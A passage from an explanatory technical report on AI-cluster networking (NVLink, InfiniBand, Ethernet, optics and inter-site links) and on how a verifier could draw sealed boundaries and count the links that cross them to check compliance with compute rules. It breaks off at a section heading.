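# Network links and co-packaged optics at the boundary of governed AI compute

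## Networks, optics and sealed boundaries in an AI cluster

AI developers train and run large models on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many of a neural network's arithmetic operations at once. Governments and researchers have proposed rules for how people may use these chips, for example a ceiling on the size of a training run. "Governed compute" means AI hardware under such rules, where an outside party wants to check or enforce compliance. The prover operates the hardware and claims to comply, and the verifier checks that claim. Many proposals put a sealed boundary around the hardware. This is a physical surface, such as a server case or the doors of a rack, meant to prevent tampering inside it or ensure that tampering leaves evidence.

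A sealed server still needs cables to carry data in and out, and those cables also determine how large a computer it can join. In Cisco's published network design for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU has its own network card with two ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). With both ports in use, 144 fast links leave a single rack, not counting storage and management. If these links connect to hundreds of similar racks, the 72 GPUs can help train a frontier model. Without those connections, they can still run a model that fits in one rack or train a small one, and the seal looks the same either way.

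### Why training needs the network

Developers train a model in steps. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs and compute a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter. Each number shows how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The accelerators then adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

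A single group of accelerators would take far too long over this, so developers use data parallelism. They load a copy of the model onto each of N groups and give each copy a different part of the batch. Copy number i ends up with its own gradient g_i, and every copy then needs the average:

g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

All copies apply the same update, w_new = w_old − η·g, where w stands for the parameters and η for a small step size, so they stay identical. If they skipped the exchange, each would follow its own g_i, and the developer would end up with N different models, each trained on one N-th of the data. Engineers call the averaging an all-reduce. It is one of several operations called collectives, in which all members of a group send and receive together. Some variants of data parallelism let the copies work alone for many steps between exchanges, which reduces traffic but doesn't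 eliminate it.

The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and in ordinary synchronous training no GPU can move on until the averaged gradient has arrived. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that the slowest transfer sets the length of each round of communication in the clusters where OpenAI and Microsoft train their largest models. During one training job on 50,000 GPUs, a single optical module on a switch glitched and repeatedly dropped the links to three of the job's servers. The whole job's throughput fell by about a quarter for the minute this lasted.

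Inference, the running of a finished model, differs from training because the parameters no longer change. Two copies of the model answering different users therefore have nothing to exchange and could be in different countries. Several proposals for governing chips rely on this difference, since restricting links between groups of chips would hinder training much more than inference.

Small units may be hard to seal, because one copy of a large model can need fast links well beyond a single server. The copy does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share it must constantly exchange intermediate results, in inference as well as in training. Separate copies need no link between them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by nacicankaya on monitoring data centers, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models with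 units of 4 servers that read the prompt and units of 18 servers that generated the answer.

### The path of a gradient

The fastest links in a cluster form the scale-up network, which lets a limited group of accelerators work almost as one processor. NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up network, gives each GPU in the current Vera Rubin generation 3.6 terabytes per second, counted over both directions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way, nine times the 1.6 Tb/s of the same GPU's connection to other racks. NVLink connects a group of 72 GPUs in one rack. AMD's Helios rack also groups 72 GPUs, according to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026). Google's tightly linked groups are much larger. Its pods of TPUs, the company's own accelerators, can exceed 9,000 chips, according to nacicankaya.

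A gradient that has to go further enters the scale-out network, the InfiniBand or Ethernet fabric that joins servers and racks into a cluster. Suppose the receiving server is in another row of the same hall. The sender's network card fetches the gradient from the accelerator's memory, cuts it into packets and labels each packet with the memory address where its contents belong on the receiving server. The card sends the packets as electrical signals to a pluggable transceiver, a removable module at the edge of the server that converts between electrical signals and light. A fibre carries the light to a leaf switch, the type of switch closest to the servers. Another transceiver there turns the light back into electrical signals, and the switch chip looks up each packet's destination.

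If the destination is connected to the same leaf switch, the switch sends the packet directly to it. Otherwise, the leaf switch sends the packet, again as light, to a spine switch, which connects the leaf switches. The spine switch forwards the packet to the destination's leaf switch, which passes it to the receiving card. The card then writes the contents into its accelerator's memory. This longer route crosses three switches and four fibres. Each fibre has a transceiver at both ends, so the gradient changes between electricity and light eight times.

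In practice the gradient travels in pieces over many paths. The clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe split each card's output over several parallel networks, called planes, for instance using four 200 Gb/s links instead of one 800 Gb/s link. The card then spreads the packets of a single transfer over more than a hundred paths through these planes, so someone watching one fibre between two switches would see only a small part of any one gradient.

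The longer route is only slightly slower. On one of these clusters, a two-byte message took 5.09 microseconds between GPUs under the same leaf switch and 6.54 microseconds through a spine switch, while large transfers ran at about 770 Gb/s in both cases. The network therefore does little to keep a training job inside one row or group of racks. Network engineers have worked hard to achieve this because it lets them place jobs anywhere. Confining a job requires removing or restricting links.

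The scale-across network joins clusters in different buildings or sites into one training system. In *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures*, a presentation from the chip company Broadcom, Shah (2026) places scale-up inside the rack, scale-out across racks and scale-across between data centers, with Ethernet in all three. Going from scale-out to scale-across can require little additional engineering. Araujo and colleagues report extending the same addressing scheme to forward packets between clusters.

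### Traffic inside the data center and traffic to the outside

Network engineers call traffic among machines inside a data center "east-west" and traffic between the data center and the outside world "north-south". East-west traffic includes gradients, the data that servers read from storage, and the checkpoints (saved states of the model) that they write back. A user's prompt, the model's answer and an engineer's remote login are north-south traffic.

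An AI cluster's links to the outside carry far less data than its internal network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the reference design for a cluster of up to 576 servers with eight GPUs each, recommends at least two 100 Gb/s links to the outside. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which covers the same design, specifies 800 Gb/s in each direction for one port of the compute network. The recommended minimum for the whole cluster is a quarter of the capacity of a single internal port. An uplink of this size suits prompts, answers and files. An operator would want far more capacity to share a synchronous training run with another site, and the extra fibres would be visible to anyone who inspected the building.

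A server in this design connects to four networks. The compute fabric carries gradients and other traffic among accelerators, and the storage fabric carries datasets and checkpoints. The in-band management network handles job scheduling, user access and downloads from outside. The out-of-band network reaches the management controllers of the servers, switches, storage and power strips, and it also carries the traffic that manages the InfiniBand fabric. Its ports run at only about 1 Gb/s, which is far too slow for training, but an administrator can use it to reconfigure everything else. A boundary that covered only the compute fabric would leave this path open.

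The four networks are not always physically separate. In NVIDIA's design, the two management networks share one set of Ethernet equipment, and software settings keep them apart. This is normal and sensible where the operator trusts its own administrators, but a verifier has less reason to rely on this separation because the prover controls the settings. nacicankaya argues that a wire's location gives more robust assurance than packet addresses, and that physically separate networks leave fewer paths to cover.

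### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Both kinds of scale-out network offer remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, each machine's main processor handles every message and copies it between areas of memory. With RDMA, a network card places data directly in another machine's memory, leaving the processors on both sides free for other work. Ordinary networking would not keep up with cards running at 800 Gb/s.

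InfiniBand became established in supercomputing and has supported RDMA from the start. It is a complete system with its own cards, switches and central management software. A sender transmits only when the next device has announced free buffer space, so congestion does not cause the network to drop packets. NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, also lists adaptive routing, which steers packets around busy links, and SHARP, which lets switches carry out part of a collective. In an all-reduce, for example, a switch can add up the gradients passing through it and send on only the sum.

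Ethernet is the general-purpose network of offices and data centers, with switches from many competing suppliers. NVIDIA says it was designed for enterprise applications and north-south traffic, where the bursts of different users tend to even out. In a collective, thousands of cards start sending at the same moment, so their bursts coincide. To use RDMA on Ethernet, engineers wrap the RDMA messages in ordinary internet packets, which is called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes RoCE as the dominant transport in Ethernet-based AI clusters and lists its weaknesses. RoCE is designed for packets that arrive nearly in order, and it spreads traffic too coarsely over the available paths. It also relies on a lossless mode in which an overloaded switch signals its neighbours to pause, and these pauses can spread backwards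 through the network.

Two remedies were in large-scale use by 2026, and they differ in whether they keep the lossless mode. Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet system, keeps it and adds hardware in the cards and switches that chooses a path for each packet separately. Khashab and colleagues put its total deployment at more than a million GPUs. Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) switches the lossless mode off, lets the network drop packets and has the cards resend only the missing ones. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sivaramu, Tootoonchian and Wang, 2026) presents it as an open specification, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. OpenAI has used MRC to train its recent frontier models. All of these papers come from companies that build, sell or operate the equipment, so their performance figures call for some caution. Araujo and colleagues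 say they had no large deployment on which to compare MRC directly with plain RoCE. There is less reason to doubt that both systems work at very large scale.

Sales have accordingly shifted from InfiniBand to Ethernet. InfiniBand held over 80 percent of sales in AI back-end networks (the east-west networks among accelerators) when the research firm Dell'Oro Group began covering them in late 2023, according to its *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). Dell'Oro's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) reports that Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the same quarter, and Dell'Oro attributes much of that increase to upgrades of existing clusters. Ethernet extended its lead again in the second quarter,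 according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. These are shares of sales, not of installed equipment, so an inspector will probably still find a good deal of InfiniBand in existing halls.

The choice between InfiniBand and Ethernet matters less for counting or closing links than for determining who controls the paths. A Vera Rubin rack offers either one at the same bandwidth and through the same type of card, with two 800 Gb/s links per GPU (chuanli11, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72*). A rule that covered only InfiniBand ports would miss most new clusters. In an InfiniBand fabric, central management software sets the routes. In the MRC clusters, technicians load a fixed forwarding table into each switch at installation, and the sending card picks the path for every packet. A verifier who hoped to enforce a limit through switch settings would therefore need to look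 in a different place in each case.

### Copper, fibre and transceivers

Copper is cheap and needs no conversion to light, but it severely weakens fast signals. At the newest signalling rate, roughly 200 Gb/s on each lane (one of the parallel channels that make up a link), the signal can lose up to 45 decibels, according to nacicankaya. At that loss, the receiving electronics have to reconstruct the data from about one part in 30,000 of the original power. This limits copper to a few metres, in practice the inside of a rack. NVLink runs over copper in the 72-GPU racks because the distances there are short enough.

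Glass fibre loses much less. Single-mode fibre, used for long links, loses about 0.4 decibels, or 9 percent of the light, per kilometre. Its core is about 9 micrometres wide, so narrow that light can take only one path through it. Multimode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide, and light takes many paths of slightly different lengths through it. Parts of each pulse therefore arrive at different times, and the pulse spreads out. The faster the pulses follow one another, the shorter the distance they travel before they overlap. However, multimode fibre works with cheaper lasers.

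| Medium | Typical reach | Data rates in 2026 | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | up to 3–5 m | 800 Gb/s; 1.6 Tb/s in the draft standard | inside the rack |
| Multimode fibre | 100 m at 400 Gb/s | 400 and 800 Gb/s ports | server to leaf switch, nearby racks |
| Single-mode fibre, short-reach modules | 500 m at 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s | leaf to spine switch, across a hall |
| Single-mode fibre, long-reach modules | 10–40 km at a wavelength of 1,310 nm; 40 to over 120 km at 1,550 nm | varies with distance; 800 Gb/s at long reach in the draft standard | between buildings and sites |

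The reaches come from nacicankaya, and they shrink as data rates rise. Multimode fibre is close to its limit at 200 Gb/s per lane, and the standards bodies are concentrating on single-mode fibre for 1.6 Tb/s links. NVIDIA still specifies multimode cables for the 800 Gb/s compute network of its DGX B300 clusters, so both types will remain in use for years.

The dominant switch speed in AI networks was 800 Gb/s in the first half of 2026, and suppliers had only begun to ship samples of 1.6 Tb/s models. The Ethernet standard for 1.6 Tb/s, IEEE 802.3dj, covers copper and single-mode fibre with reaches of up to 40 km, according to Converge Digest. It was still in balloting in August, when D'Ambrosia (2026) sent the latest ballot results to an IEEE 802.3 mailing list. Electronic Design's *2026 Ethernet Forecast* gives late 2026 as the expected completion date.

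A pluggable transceiver is about the size of a finger and slides into a socket on the front of a switch or at the edge of a server. When it sends data, electrical signals enter through a row of contacts, and a signal processor cleans them up. A driver circuit then varies the light of a laser, either by changing the current through the laser or by using a separate modulator. Today's modules use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. When the transceiver receives data, a photodiode turns the light into a very small electric current, an amplifier strengthens it, and the signal processor determines which of the four levels was sent. An 800 Gb/s module does this on eight lanes of 100 Gb/s or four of 200 Gb/s at once. Some newer modules omit the signal processor to save power and leave its work to the chip in the switch or card.

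A socket for these modules can take different kinds of connection. The Broadcom card that Shah presents accepts copper cables as well as several kinds of optical module, and an operator can usually replace a short-reach module with a long-reach one in the same socket. This matters for sealed hardware because a link from an open socket might end in the next rack or in another building.

Optical links also fail often. Khashab and colleagues write that a large cluster has hundreds of thousands of fragile cables and that a noticeable share of them malfunction, sometimes only because dust from the construction site has settled on a connector. Araujo and colleagues add that a technician who repairs one link tends to disturb its neighbours. Technicians clean and swap these parts throughout the life of a cluster, so a seal must either enclose them and allow for frequent legitimate opening, or leave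 them outside and tolerate people handling the ends of its links every day.

Chip makers have begun to replace the removable module with co-packaged optics (CPO), in which the optical engine sits in the same package as a chip. The optical engine modulates outgoing light and detects incoming light.

### Four places to put the boundary

The verifier wants assurance that nothing bypasses the sealed boundary, and the prover wants to keep model weights, data and customers' secrets from the verifier. Where they draw the boundary determines which links they have to argue about.

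The sealed boundary could be drawn around the package, the server, the rack or the hall. The package, which houses the chip and usually its memory, is the smallest, and every link crosses it, including the scale-up links. A server's case encloses the scale-up network in NVIDIA's eight-GPU machines, but not in an NVL72 rack, where NVLink connects GPUs in 18 separate trays. A sealed rack encloses those copper links too and leaves mainly fibres on the outside. A sealed hall encloses the entire cluster, so only north-south and scale-across links cross it, and these are few enough to inspect one by one. However, a complete training run can take place inside the hall, and its only trace in the traffic at the walls would be the commands that start it and the files that go in and come out. Large scale-up groups create the same problem for smaller units. nacicankaya warns that a whole frontier training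 run could finish inside one of Google's TPU pods without any of its traffic passing a monitor on the links between pods.

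## How sealed units are joined into one cluster, and how to count the links

Operators build large clusters by plugging standard servers into standard switches, which doesn't require opening a sealed case. According to nacicankaya, xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster, with about 200,000 GPUs, from a Supermicro catalogue product. Each unit of that product holds 32 servers with eight GPUs each. If an inspector had sealed all 25,000 servers at the factory, xAI could have assembled the same cluster without breaking a seal. The work can also go quickly. Khashab and colleagues write that Colossus reached full capacity in four months.

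A verifier who relies on sealed servers or racks needs to know how large a cluster the operator could build from them and which links leave each unit.

### How far ordinary switches can scale

Network designers can calculate the maximum size of a cluster from k, the number of ports on a switch. In a two-tier leaf-spine network, each leaf switch connects half of its ports to endpoints (the network ports of servers) and the other half to spine switches. Each leaf therefore has as much capacity towards the spines as towards its endpoints, which makes the network non-blocking: all endpoints can send at full speed at once.

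A leaf switch has k/2 links to the spines and sends one to each of k/2 spine switches. Each spine switch has k ports and gives one to each leaf, so the network can have at most k leaves. The total is:

k leaves × k/2 endpoints per leaf = k²/2 endpoints

This takes k leaf switches and k/2 spine switches, or 3k/2 in all.

To go further, designers add a third tier. The spine switches now use only half of their ports for leaves and the other half for a new layer of core switches. A block of k/2 leaves and k/2 spines holds k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 endpoints and has the same number of links to the core. Each core switch gives one port to each block, so there can be k blocks:

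k blocks × k²/4 endpoints per block = k³/4 endpoints

| Ports per switch | Endpoints with two tiers | Switches for two tiers | Endpoints with three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 96 | 65,536 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 216 | 746,496 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 768 | 33,554,432 |

The operator has some choice over k. A switch with 512 ports of 200 Gb/s has the same total capacity, 102.4 Tb/s, as one with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, but the 128-port version supports only 8,192 endpoints in two tiers. The multi-plane networks introduced earlier use the higher port count to connect more cards. With four planes of 200 Gb/s, up to 131,072 cards can communicate at their full 800 Gb/s, using 768 switches per plane. Khashab and colleagues give the same maximum for two tiers, but for three tiers they give 16 million, about half of what the formula yields, so an actual design can be well below the theoretical size.

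An endpoint in these formulas is a port, and the number of accelerators per port varies. A GB300 rack with two 400 Gb/s ports per GPU takes up 144 endpoints if all the ports join one network. A two-tier network of 64-port switches would hold 14 such racks, or about 1,000 GPUs, compared with 2,048 GPUs if each had one port. Every port the operator reserves for storage or links to another building further reduces the number of GPUs the network can hold.

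A network can also be larger than the formula allows if the operator accepts some blocking. If each leaf switch uses three-quarters of its ports for endpoints and one-quarter for spines, the maximum rises by half, from k²/2 to 3k²/4. But when all endpoints send to other leaves at once, each gets only a third of its normal rate. A verifier should therefore not treat k²/2 as a hard limit on the number of chips an operator could connect.

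Most networks are smaller than the maximum, so designers can either leave spine switches partly empty or use fewer, full ones. Khashab and colleagues describe replacing 100 spine switches that are each one-tenth full with 10 full ones, which connect to every leaf through ten parallel links. Both versions carry the same traffic, but the 100 sparse switches could take ten times as many leaves without new spines, while the full ones have no free ports. An inspector who counts only the cables in use would miss this difference.

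The formulas also treat every link as working. In a test on 60 servers, Khashab and colleagues removed 10 percent of the links between leaves and spines. The bandwidth of the slowest pairs of GPUs fell by 11 percent, but the network stayed connected. Cutting or closing some of the links between switches would therefore slow a cluster without splitting it into smaller ones.

### Many weaker chips in one system

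Ordinary switches join sealed units at the speed of the scale-out network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 extends the much faster scale-up network across racks, using optical links to combine many relatively weak chips.

Huawei's technical paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system with 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors in 48 servers. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold only switches. *StrataCL* (2026), which presents communication software for the same system, identifies the accelerator as the Ascend 910C.

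Each server contains seven switch chips, and each of these has 16 links to the switch racks. The switch racks hold seven groups of 16 chips. Each of these chips has 48 ports and connects one to each server, which is why there are 48 servers. This is a leaf-spine network, with the leaf switches inside the servers and the spine switches in the racks. The cluster has 48 servers × 7 leaf chips × 16 links = 5,376 links between the servers and the switch racks.

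According to Huawei, bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within one server, and a message takes less than a microsecond longer, so the server's case makes almost no difference to how the chips work together. Huawei's recommended setup for DeepSeek-R1 spreads the answer-generating part of one copy of the model over 160 accelerators, the equivalent of 20 servers. Sealing each server and closing its fast links would break up the linked system for inference as well as for training.

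Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that each chip has about a third of the performance of an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The system has 5.3 times as many chips as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, so it delivers almost twice the computing power. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers of 400 Gb/s and estimate that the system draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVIDIA rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the same number of transceivers, but at 800 Gb/s, and gives a power draw of 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for NVIDIA's, a ratio of 3.9.

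These transceiver and power figures come from analysts and the press, while the chip count and layout come from Huawei. The layout makes the transceiver count plausible. The 5,376 links have 10,752 ends, so if each module serves two ends, they need 5,376 modules. That would leave 1,536 modules, or four per accelerator, for the scale-out network.

By Huawei's account, the design is widely used. The company said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 supernodes with the Ascend 910C had been deployed, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is Huawei's term for a group of servers on one scale-up network. The successor to the 910C supernode, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 accelerators in 128 compute cabinets and 32 switch cabinets, which occupy about 1,000 square metres. Techzine's *Huawei unveils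 Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that Huawei planned to begin commercial sales in the fourth quarter of 2026. A boundary around each rack would split a scale-up group of this size into more than a hundred parts.

A buyer of other sealed servers could not easily copy CloudMatrix. Huawei designed the accelerators and the switches together, and each half of an Ascend 910 has seven transceivers for this network. An operator can extend a scale-up network beyond the case only if the manufacturer has routed its links outside it. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers these links stay inside, so an operator who leaves the seals intact can use only the slower scale-out ports, which are still enough to build a cluster like Colossus.

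### Links between sites

A boundary around the hall encloses all of these networks, but the operator can still connect the hall to another hall. Distance makes this harder. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through glass fibre, so a message needs 0.6 milliseconds to cover 120 km, about 90 times as long as Araujo and colleagues measured for a trip through a spine switch inside a cluster.

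The delay also makes it harder to use the full capacity of the link. A sender normally keeps a copy of its data until the receiver confirms arrival. Over 120 km, the confirmation comes back at least 1.2 milliseconds after the data is sent, and in that time a sender at 800 Gb/s transmits another 120 megabytes. Network cards designed for a single hall may reach their limit on unconfirmed data long before then and stop sending until confirmations arrive.

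Engineers are working on ways around this. *MatchRDMA* (2026) proposes that transmission equipment at the sending site confirm receipt of the data on behalf of the distant receiver, so the card keeps sending. The equipment limits these early confirmations to a rate the receiving site can absorb. The paper also cites a 2025 field trial of language-model training across several data centers, over 120 km at 800 Gb/s.

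The longest distance, 200 km, comes from laboratory tests presented by a supplier, the network company 1Finity, in *AI is Ready. Network is Not!* (Ashrafi, Sugiyama and Fukumitsu, 2026). The company reports no measurable loss of throughput with its own card, while a conventional card slowed down. The charts go up to only 100 Gb/s, and the company was looking for partners to try the product, so the tests provide little evidence of how such links perform in a large training run.

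The evidence that developers use several sites at all is stronger. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest first-generation Gemini model on accelerators in multiple data centers. Copies of the model exchanged gradients between sites, while the links within each copy stayed inside one tightly connected group of accelerators.

An inspector may struggle to tell a scale-across link from an older kind of connection. Companies have long linked their data centers to back up data, keep copies of it and move workloads. Ashrafi and colleagues distinguish these uses from scale-across, but a fast fibre to another site can serve either purpose, and the operator has a legitimate reason to own one.

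Thresholds for individual clusters have a related weakness. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports a discussion in which some experts on chip export controls noted that if a customer could split a sensitive workload across roughly ten rented clusters, regulators might have to set their monitoring threshold ten times lower. A rule for sealed halls would have the same problem if it counted the chips in each hall but ignored the links between halls.

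### An export rule based on chip-to-chip bandwidth

The US government has already tried to regulate AI chips partly by the speed of their connections. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, restricted sales to China of chips that both exceeded a set level of processing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions.

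NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. NVIDIA then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but could exchange only 400 gigabytes per second. It later reduced the link bandwidth of its newer H100 in a similar way and sold that version as the H800. The A800 and H800 both complied with the rule.

In October 2023, BIS replaced the interconnect condition with limits based on total processing performance and performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. BIS added the density measure because buyers could otherwise have combined a larger number of smaller chips to get the same computing power.

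DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800's reduced link speed affected only NVLink, inside each server. DeepSeek could still use InfiniBand between servers, and Huawei's paper describes the H800 clusters on which DeepSeek runs its models as having 400 Gb/s InfiniBand links. DeepSeek's engineers also adapted the model and its training software to the slower NVLink, for instance by limiting how many servers each piece of text had to be sent to.

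The 2022 threshold limited each chip's bandwidth but not the number of chips a buyer could connect, so it is weak evidence about rules that would limit both. It does show that a manufacturer can adjust a product within months to fall just below a published bandwidth limit, and that skilled engineers can train a strong model on the adjusted product. BIS has since moved towards conditions on customers. When it opened a path for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China in January 2026, the licences required sellers to identify users and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to Tang and Tran.

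### What to record for each link

A verifier counts the links by choosing a boundary and listing every cable and fibre that crosses it. The list should give each one's purpose, medium, direction, rate and far end.

The purpose entry shows the verifier what traffic to expect. The operator can change it more easily than any other entry, because the same port can often carry training traffic one day and stored files the next. The medium, copper or fibre, limits how far the link can reach and determines how someone could monitor it.

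A verifier will get different totals for the same equipment depending on whether they count fibres, cables or ports. Most links use separate fibres for each direction, but Google's TPU pods send both directions through a single fibre, as nacicankaya notes. One common type of 400 Gb/s multimode link has eight lanes in each direction, so it uses 16 fibres.

The rate should be the maximum the port can carry, since traffic may be low during an inspection. The rate is also a steadier measure than the number of links. Each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection in a GB300 rack can appear as two 400 Gb/s links or four 200 Gb/s links, but the rack's total is 57.6 Tb/s in each direction in both cases.

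A verifier may have to follow a link through several rooms to find its far end. In the multi-plane networks that Khashab and colleagues describe, cables from the network cards run into boxes that redistribute the fibres among the switches. These boxes have no electronics and would not appear in a software inventory. The verifier has to trace each fibre through the box to the next active device, because fibres that leave a server in one cable may end at four different switches.

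Each link has two ends, so a verifier can check the list for the servers against the list for the switches, and the two should match. In CloudMatrix, the servers have 5,376 links to the switch racks, and the switch racks have 7 × 16 × 48 = 5,376 ports. All ports are in use, so a 49th server would need more switches. If the operator of a similar system declared only 40 servers, 896 ports should be empty, and the verifier could inspect them.

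### A server, a rack and a hall

The table applies this method to three boundaries. The server is an eight-GPU machine from the Supermicro unit, the rack is a GB300 NVL72, and the hall contains 200,000 GPUs. The rates are per direction.

| Boundary | Purpose | Medium | Direction of traffic | Rate | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Training and other traffic among GPUs | Fibre | Both | 8 × 400 Gb/s = 3.2 Tb/s | Leaf switches |
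| Server | Storage | Fibre | Both, in bursts | 4 × 200 Gb/s = 0.8 Tb/s | Storage switches |
| Server | In-band management | Copper or fibre | Both | Depends on the site | Ethernet switches, then outside |
| Server | Out-of-band management | Copper | Both | About 1 Gb/s | Management switch |
| Rack | Training and other traffic among GPUs | Fibre | Both | 72 × 800 Gb/s = 57.6 Tb/s | Leaf switches |
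| Rack | Storage and in-band management | Mostly fibre | Both | Depends on the cards in the trays | Storage and Ethernet switches |
| Rack | Out-of-band management | Copper | Both | About 1 Gb/s per port | Management switches |
| Hall | Users' prompts and answers | Single-mode fibre | Mostly outward | About 600 Gb/s in total (estimate) | Operator's wider network |
| Hall | Administration, datasets, finished models | Single-mode fibre | Both | Depends on the site | Staff and other storage |
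| Hall | Scale-across, if any | Single-mode fibre | Both | Should match the declaration | Another site |

nacicankaya counts 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s for a unit of 32 servers, which gives the storage rate per server. Newer machines have faster links. NVIDIA's current eight-GPU server design uses 800 Gb/s ports for the compute network, which doubles the compute rate per server to 6.4 Tb/s.

Huawei's CloudMatrix server also has eight accelerators, but it has 112 links to the scale-up switches and 16 to the scale-out network, one for each half of each accelerator. A single card handles management, storage and traffic to the outside. The scale-up and scale-out links add up to 128 fast links for traffic among accelerators, compared with eight in the NVIDIA-based server. A rule that allowed a fixed number of links per server would treat these two machines very unequally.

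The rack's list leaves out NVLink. A GB200 NVL72, the previous generation of the same rack, contains 18 NVLink switches and 5,184 copper cables, according to *InfiniteHBD* (2025). With a boundary around the rack, the verifier doesn't have to inspect each switch and cable. The scale-out links in a Vera Rubin rack total 115.2 Tb/s. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 cards can each handle 800 Gb/s of storage traffic, so if each of the rack's 18 compute trays had one, they would add 14.4 Tb/s, or an eighth of the scale-out total.

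### Traffic through the walls of a hall

nacicankaya estimated how much data a hall needs to exchange with its users. The calculation starts with the throughput that DeepSeek published for its own eight-GPU servers. A server that reads prompts processes about 73,700 tokens per second, and a server that writes answers produces about 14,800. A token is a word or part of a word. For a unit of 32 servers, or 256 GPUs, nacicankaya assigns six servers to prompts and 26 to answers:

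26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second

Each token of an answer goes to the user as a separate message. With its formatting, such a message takes up about 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

A cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 781 of these units, so the total is roughly 600 Gb/s. A single 800 Gb/s port, the kind one GPU uses for training traffic, could carry it.

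The estimate assumes that all GPUs serve a language model at full capacity and that nothing else crosses the wall. nacicankaya calls it a minimum and says that less critical traffic could be larger. To be safe, the cost calculation in the same note allows for 100 times as much, or 60 Tb/s.

Most of the 600 Gb/s is formatting, since the answers themselves would need only about 10 Gb/s at four bytes per token. Other kinds of models produce more data. In nacicankaya's experiments, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model, though nacicankaya considers this comparable to text with its formatting included. A verifier would therefore need to know what the hall serves, and in what format, before judging whether an uplink is too large.

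The direction of traffic also helps distinguish a chat service from training across two halls. In a chat service, prompts bring only about 1.8 megabytes per second into each unit, and about 50 times as much data leaves. Two halls that average their gradients send each other equal amounts. Heavy traffic in both directions would therefore be hard to explain as a chat service, though an operator could attribute it to file transfers.

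A capacity of 600 Gb/s is small for training but not negligible. The gradient of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. A hall could average the gradients from all its copies of the model and send only the result, and sending it would take about 27 seconds at this rate. That is slow for ordinary training, but training methods that communicate less often could use this capacity.

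### What an incomplete list misses

Listing only the compute fabric's links in order to limit training would leave out a large amount of capacity. In the 256-GPU unit, the storage ports add up to 25.6 Tb/s, a quarter of the 102.4 Tb/s of the compute ports. Based on documentation for DeepSeek's storage system, nacicankaya assumes that the storage ports run at about 6 percent of their capacity on average. About 24 Tb/s would then be free at a typical moment, some 30,000 times the unit's estimated traffic with users.

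Developers already train models over links that such a list would miss. *TensorHub* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across two data centers. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. GPUs in one data center generated the attempts, and GPUs in the other updated the model. The only connection between the sites was the general-purpose network card in each machine, at 200 Gb/s.

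After each update, TensorHub sends the new parameters over the slow connection to one group of machines at the second site, and that group passes them to the others through the fast local network. A complete training step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 seconds with a more conventional transfer method. The arrangement works because the sites exchange parameters and finished attempts, while the heavier gradient traffic stays in the first data center. The paper presents this arrangement as a way to use spare inference capacity, so an operator might set it up for ordinary commercial reasons. The two sites would look unconnected to a verifier with a list of compute links.

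A list of fast links would also leave out the management links used to control them. In CloudMatrix, each server has a card for management, storage and outside traffic, which also runs the software that configures links and routes on both fast networks. The card and every device that can send it commands therefore belong on the list.

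## Closing ports and protecting fibre runs

A list of links is accurate on the day of the inspection, but a technician can plug in a new cable within seconds. To keep the list accurate, the verifier closes every port that isn't on it, fixes the permitted cables to known endpoints, seals their connectors and protects their route. The verifier then records a detailed description of the finished installation, called a baseline, and compares the findings of later inspections with it. Guards and access control for the hall make this easier.

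### Unneeded ports and permitted cables

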